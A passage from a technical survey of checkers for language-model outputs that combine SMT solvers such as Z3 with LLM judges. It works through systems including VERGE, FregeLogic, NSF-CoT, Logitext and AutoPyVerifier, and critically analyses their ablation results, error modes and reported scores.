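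Even so, the experiment measured agreement, not correctness. Liao and colleagues note that training the single-rule verdicts to match the overall ones would have been equally valid. If the original judge was too strict about single rules, the trained judge will be too strict about the whole list as well.

To reward correctness as well, a developer needs outside evidence. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) compares each step of a model's reasoning with its other attempts, much as SelfCheckGPT does with sentences, but weights each comparison by whether the other attempt reached the right answer. The evidence need not cover every question. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, correct answers to 20 percent of the problems prevented majority-vote training from collapsing when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose the same number at random.

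## Experiments with systems that combine rules and learned judgement

Solvers miss contradictions in text they can't translate, while LLM judges can handle almost any text but raise more false alarms. Several groups have therefore built systems that contain both. Mantravadi and colleagues tested a combination of two learned models on legal documents, so we can't tell from their results what a solver would add. In some newer experiments, researchers measured the solver's contribution by removing one component at a time.

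### Sending each claim to a checker that can read it

Singh, Cassel and colleagues (2026), in *VERGE*, describe a system that answers a question, checks its answer and revises it for up to three rounds. Each round has five steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims and labels each by type.
2. Mathematical, logical and temporal claims go to Z3. The model translates each one three times, and the solver tests whether the translations are logically equivalent. At least two must agree.
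3. Commonsense, vague and probabilistic claims go to five LLM judges, which vote. Claims whose translation fails go there too.
4. The solver tests whether the remaining claims can all be true together, given the facts in the question. A claim that went to the judges enters this test as a single true-or-false variable. The model also writes linking rules, such as "a small single-digit number is less than 10", so that the solver can detect a clash with "X is greater than 10".
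5. If the claims conflict, the program works out which ones to give up, and the model rewrites the answer with that list in view.

The list in step 5 is a minimal correction set, meaning that removing all of its claims restores consistency but removing only some of them does not. An unsat core lists conflicting claims but does not identify which to remove.

Suppose an answer about the merger makes four claims, where E is the end of the audit, M the announcement and R the resignation:

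| Claim | Arrow | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A. The resignation came before the audit ended | R → E | 0.95 |
| B. The audit ended before the announcement | E → M | 0.90 |
| C. The resignation came after the announcement | M → R | 0.85 |
| D. The resignation came after the audit ended | E → R | 0.80 |

A, B and C form a cycle, and A also contradicts D. The program goes through the claims in descending order of confidence and keeps each one that is consistent with those it has already kept. It keeps A, then B, which gives the order R, E, M. It rejects C and D because neither fits that order. The correction set is therefore C and D, which is minimal because putting either back would restore a conflict.

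It is not the smallest possible set, though, because removing A alone would leave B, C and D, which agree on the order E, M, R. The program would have found this repair if A's confidence score had been the lowest. The shortcut needs only 20 solver calls for 20 claims, whereas an exhaustive search could need about a million. But it uses the confidence scores to choose which claims to remove, so if A is false but has a high score, the program prompts the model to revise two true claims.

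One of Singh and colleagues' cases includes a faulty repair suggestion. Six students give reports over three days, one each morning and one each afternoon, and neither Olivia nor Robert can take an afternoon. The model put Robert, George and Helen in the three mornings, which left Olivia with an afternoon. The solver found the conflict, and the feedback suggested choosing another option or changing Robert's slot. Changing Robert's slot can't help, because George and Helen would still hold two of the mornings, leaving only one for Olivia and Robert, who each need one. The model still chose the right option in the next round, so it must have done some of the repair itself.

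Singh and colleagues ran reduced versions of the system with GPT-OSS-120B to measure what each part contributes. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers on three of the six benchmarks and the mean over all six.

| Version | Logic-grid puzzles | Law-school admission puzzles | Humanity's Last Exam | Mean of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 91.0 | 91.7 | 30.5 | 74.5 |
| No correction sets | 88.9 | 83.0 | 21.0 | 69.4 |
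| Every claim to the solver | 90.9 | 87.4 | 15.2 | 68.3 |
| Every claim to the judges | 70.2 | 84.6 | 13.2 | 61.1 |
| Feedback gives only the unsat core | 85.3 | 89.4 | 23.2 | 67.1 |
| Feedback says only "inconsistent" | 72.5 | 89.2 | 19.8 | 63.0 |

The solver matters most on logic-grid puzzles, where a solution must satisfy many constraints at once. Sorting the claims makes no difference on these puzzles, because nearly all the claims are formal, but it doubles the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions on many subjects.

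The smaller differences are less reliable. "No correction sets" and "feedback gives only the unsat core" seem to describe the same system, but the first scores 6.4 points lower on the law-school puzzles and 11.4 points higher on a benchmark that isn't in the table. The paper doesn't explain how the two differ. A gap of a few points between other rows may also have little to do with the component being tested.

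Some of the improvement also came without much help from the solver. Only about 30 percent of the solver code that the smaller GPT-OSS-20B wrote was valid, and Singh and colleagues compare the solver's role in that case to a spell-checker's. The full system still raised this model's accuracy on FOLIO, the collection of stories with expert translations, from 40.4 to 89.2 percent, higher than the 84.7 percent GPT-OSS-120B reached with the same system. The judges ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 70.4 percent on FOLIO by itself, so most of the smaller model's gain probably came from the judges and the extra attempts.

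The system can also accept the judges' mistakes. It scores a claim 1.0 if the solver proves it, 0.9 if the judges support it and 0.7 if the solver finds it possible but unproven. It accepts a consistent answer when the average score, after a deduction for uneven scores, is at least 0.75. An answer therefore passes without any proof if the judges support all its claims, but fails if all its claims are possible but unproven. The solver also verifies the wrong statement if two of the three translations share an error. Singh and colleagues call this a "verified hallucination".

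Sorting errors are rarer but could break a cycle. The model chose the right checker for about 51 of 54 test claims, some of them deliberately misleading. The published rates imply that it sent one informal claim to the solver and two formal claims to the judges. Singh and colleagues consider sending an informal claim to the solver harmless, because a failed translation goes to the judges anyway. Sending a formal claim to the judges is worse for a contradiction checker. If "the audit ended before the announcement" goes to the judges, the solver receives a variable with no ordering in it, and the cycle disappears unless a linking rule restores it.

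Singh and colleagues report only final-answer accuracy, so precision and recall for contradictions are unknown. Sorting the claims adds coverage by design, since claims that the solver can't read still get a verdict. On logic-grid puzzles, the solver seems to help more by improving recall, because the judges alone apparently miss many joint conflicts.

### Calling the solver to break a tie

A system can also leave most decisions to learned models and use a solver only where they disagree. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, by Akinfaderin and Diallo, tested this on 960 syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. The task is to decide whether the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Language models, like people, tend to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

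Five classifiers, each a language model with a different prompt, vote on whether each syllogism is valid. If the vote is 5–0 or 4–1, the system accepts the majority answer. If it is 3–2, a language model extracts the form of each sentence, such as "all S are P" or "no S are P", and the solver Z3 checks whether the premises and the denial of the conclusion can all be true together. The argument is valid if they can't and invalid otherwise.

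Accuracy was 93.4 percent for the vote alone, 74.7 percent for Z3 alone, and 94.3 percent for the vote with Z3 as tiebreaker. There were 76 ties. Z3 reversed the majority verdict in 30 of them, 19 times correctly and 11 times wrongly, for a net gain of eight correct verdicts in 960. This is weak evidence that the solver helps, because if each reversal had been a coin toss, at least 19 of the 30 would have been correct about one time in ten. Akinfaderin and Diallo also chose the tiebreaking rule using the same 960 syllogisms, with no separate test set.

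Z3's overrides were more reliable when they changed a verdict to "valid" than when they changed it to "invalid". The published accuracies on valid and invalid arguments imply that Z3 changed five verdicts to "valid", all correctly, and 25 to "invalid", of which 14 were right and 11 wrong. Z3 calls an argument valid only if it finds a contradiction, and a garbled translation seldom produces one by accident. Garbling can easily remove a contradiction, though, which leads Z3 to call a valid argument invalid. In one wrong override, the extracting model translated "There are no humans that are not made of glass" as "no humans are made of glass", and Z3 correctly reported that the conclusion didn't follow from the mistranslated premise.

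Given these figures, an alternative would be to let Z3 overrule the vote only when it finds an argument valid. On this data, that rule would have gained five correct verdicts and lost none, while the actual rule gained eight, but five cases are too few to establish much.

If "valid" counts as the positive verdict, the Z3 tiebreaker raised precision from about 91 to 94 percent and lowered recall from about 96 to 95 percent. It can't correct an error that four or five of the models share, because the system then ignores Z3's verdict. When Z3 also decided 4–1 votes, accuracy fell to 91.7 percent.

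Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026), in *NSF-CoT*, combine a solver and a learned judge in one checker that examines every step of a model's written reasoning. The method turns the given facts and each step into simple logical statements. It then estimates which facts the model relied on, using a counterfactual test of how much each fact mattered to the step. An SMT solver and an LLM entailment judge together produce three scores:

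- **Groundedness** is whether the full set of facts supports the step.
- **Validity** is whether the facts the model relied on support it.
- **Utility** is whether the step helps reach the final answer.

Suppose the facts state that the audit ended in March and that the resignation and the fall in the company's share price both came in May. The step "the resignation came after the audit" is grounded, but it is not valid if the model relied only on the fall in the share price.

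On three question-answering datasets, NSF-CoT detected unfaithful reasoning better than three other approaches, which alter the reasoning or monitor the model's behaviour. None of the three is a version of NSF-CoT with the solver or the judge removed, so the comparison can't show which of the two produced the gain. The judge is designed to add coverage by ruling on steps that the solver can't settle. A translation error can still cause the solver to give a wrong result, and the estimate of what the model relied on can also be wrong.

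*CPUNeSy* (2026) attributes much of the remaining error in solver systems to a missing check. In the many systems it reviews, a language model writes the premises and the solver uses them without any test of whether the source supports them. *CPUNeSy* tests each statement against the source before accepting it as a premise. In the syllogism about glass, this test would have to reject "no humans are made of glass". Deciding whether a source supports a statement still requires uncertain judgement about ordinary language, but that judgement now happens at an earlier stage, where an error does less damage.

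### Turning confidence into weights

VERGE's program uses confidence only to order claims. In weighted maximum satisfiability, a solver instead treats each confidence score as a weight and looks for the consistent set of claims with the greatest total. In the merger example, B, C and D are consistent and weigh 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80 = 2.55. The heaviest consistent set that includes A is A and B, at 1.85. The weighted solver therefore drops A, whereas the step-by-step program kept A and dropped C and D.

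Conflicts can also have weights. Suppose one answer is that the audit ended in March (confidence 0.9), another is that the auditors were still interviewing staff in May (0.6), and an NLI classifier gives a contradiction probability of 0.87. In a simple scheme, the penalty is 0.87 for keeping both answers and 0.6 for dropping the second, so the solver drops the second. If the classifier had given 0.5, the solver would have kept both despite the suspected contradiction.

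Two earlier systems, BeliefBank (2021) and ConCoRD (2022), established this approach. BeliefBank stored a model's answers to yes-or-no questions and used a list of rules relating the facts, together with a weighted solver, to choose which answers to reverse. ConCoRD used an NLI classifier to identify the relations between answers, so nobody had to write the rules. This greatly widens coverage because the classifier works on ordinary language. But if the classifier compares answers only in pairs, the solver misses the original merger contradiction, because the three statements conflict only when taken together.

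Adding the weights can also count one mistake several times. If B, C and D all come from the same misreading of a date, their combined weight of 2.55 reflects a single error, and the solver discards the true claim A. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models' errors about event order cluster in this way.

*Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Oh, Stern and colleagues, 2026) describes Logitext, a system that gives the language model a larger role inside the solver. Logitext extends an ordinary SMT solver with a language model that decides whether a piece of text meets a condition stated in plain language.

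Their main example is a policy for moderating online messages. A message is disruptive if it is addressed at a group (C1), the group is defined by something like nationality or race (C2), and the message contains bias (C3), violence (C4) or genocide (C5). Nobody could write a formula for "bias", but the structure around it is simple:

disruptive = C1 and C2 and (C3 or C4 or C5)

To classify a message, the language model judges the five conditions and the solver combines the results. Logitext can also work in reverse and find a message that fits the policy in a particular way, such as a disruptive message without violence or genocide:

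1. Z3 picks a truth value for each condition so that the formula holds.
2. The language model writes a message to match.
3. The model checks the message against each condition and revises it if any fails, for a fixed number of rounds.
4. If no message passes, Z3 excludes that combination and picks another. If none is left, Logitext reports that no solution exists.

An ordinary solver returns "unsatisfiable" only when it has proved that no solution exists. Logitext can also return it because the language model failed to write a suitable message or misjudged one that was suitable, so the result does not guarantee that no solution exists.

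Oh and colleagues compared a language model working alone with the same model judging conditions while the Z3 solver handled the logic. They used five moderation policies, the longest with about 20 conditions. The solver's advantage in classifying messages was large with small models and shrank with stronger ones, but its advantage in listing every valid combination of conditions stayed very large. GPT-5 missed over 99 percent of the combinations that Z3 found, and GPT-4o-mini missed all of them.

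Part of that second gap comes from the length of the list. Twenty true-or-false conditions have about a million combinations, and even if only a small share are valid, a model may not be able to write them all out. The solver improves recall by finding many more of the valid cases, but it can't improve the judgement of any single condition, so if the language model misreads a joke as bias, the mistake carries through the formula.

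A weighted solver removes contradictions, but a system can also keep them and limit their effects. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a solver that accepted two conflicting verdicts from a judge could prove anything. FregeLogic avoids this by returning to the vote when a syllogism's premises contradict each other. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't make everything provable. The system asks an LLM judge separately whether it can verify a statement and whether it can refute it. If the judge does both, the system records the contradiction and prevents unrelated conclusions from following, but it doesn't correct the judge's error.

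### Learning the rules from examples

In all of these systems, people designed the logic and learned models supplied the judgements. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, have a language model write the rules as well. The starting point is a set of model outputs that someone has labelled right or wrong. The search for a good set of checks then runs as follows:

1. A language model reads the task and some labelled examples and writes several small sets of checks in Python.
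2. A program runs each set on all the labelled outputs and scores how well its verdicts match the labels. Larger sets lose points, and sets that the search has seldom explored gain some.
3. The model examines outputs that the leading set wrongly accepted or wrongly rejected and diagnoses what went wrong.
4. It writes up to three revised sets, and the program scores them too.
5. After 20 rounds, the program returns the best set, which contains between one and six checks.

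The table shows the best result for each benchmark. The first three columns of figures are F1 scores, and the last is GPT-4.1's accuracy before and after it could run the checks on its own drafts.

| Benchmark | First set | Final set | Final set on another model's answers | GPT-4.1 without and with the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 38.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 | 36.7 → 43.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 47.4 | 79.6 | 78.7 | 39.0 → 42.9% |
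| ComplexFuncBench (using tools) | 55.6 | 96.4 | 74.3 | 61.7 → 63.3% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 29.4 | 81.5 | 79.5 | 34.7 → 51.7% |

The gains from the search look larger than they are because some of the first sets did little or no better than rejecting every answer. The scores are consistent with an average of two F1 values, one for recognising right answers and one for wrong answers. On that measure, a set that rejected every AIME answer would score 38.8, the same as the first set. The largest gain in the study, from 30.1 to 85.1 on ComplexFuncBench with GPT-5.4, started just above the 27.7 that a set would score by rejecting everything.

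The final scores are also optimistic, because they come from the same labelled outputs that guided the search. The test on another model's answers is harder, but it uses the same questions. Many sets still scored well on it, but GPT-5.4's set for ComplexFuncBench fell from 85.1 to 49.7, no better than its first version. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka did not run an LLM judge on the same outputs, so the experiment can't show whether learned rules beat learned judgement.

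After the search, there were more checks for internal consistency and fewer that only look for required content, but format checks were still the most common. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka show this shift in a chart without giving percentages. One surviving consistency check rejects a mathematical answer that states two different final results. It needs no answer key, and the contradictions it finds are real if the program extracts both results correctly.

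Other surviving checks are closer to statistical correlations. One rejects a mathematical answer if the word "try" appears twelve or more times, presumably because models that keep trying tend to be stuck. Another, for travel requests, looks for "taxi", "cab" or "ride" in the user's request and then requires a successful taxi search if that tool is available. As printed, the code would also match the "cab" in "cabin", so a flight request that mentions cabin class could fail the check because there was no successful taxi search.

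These checks share features of both symbolic and learned verifiers. Like other symbolic verifiers, they are code that anyone can read, and they always give the same verdict on the same input. But their rules come from data, as a classifier's parameters do, and can fit the examples without being true in general. A person who reads the code can find and fix an error such as "cab" in a minute, which nobody can do with a classifier's parameters.

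The checks also depend on a language model, which extracts the fields they need from the question and the answer before the Python runs. On AIME, one of these fields is a "reference answer". The model probably supplied its own solution here, because checks against the official solution should separate right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, and these scored only 80.1. If so, the Python compares one model's answer with another's, and much of the judgement is still learned.

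When GPT-4.1 used the checks as a tool, its accuracy rose most on IFBench, by 17.0 points, or about 51 of the 300 tasks. Many of those tasks have requirements that code can test exactly, such as a number of words or paragraphs. On AIME, GPT-4.1 got four more answers right out of 60. It again worked on the questions used in the search, so the gains might be smaller on new questions. The checks give a verdict on every output, so better coverage can't explain the improvement. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka don't report precision and recall separately.

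*Codifying the Judge* describes a system that uses programs first and a learned judge second, the reverse of FregeLogic's order. A language model turns grading criteria into many small programs that compare two responses, and the system combines their verdicts. When the combined verdict is uncertain, an LLM judge decides. The main benefit is lower cost, since running a program is far cheaper than calling a model, and changing one criterion doesn't require a new model call for every item. The programs choose the better of two responses and don't check specifically for contradictions. If most of them shared an error, the combined verdict would look confident and the case would not go to the judge.
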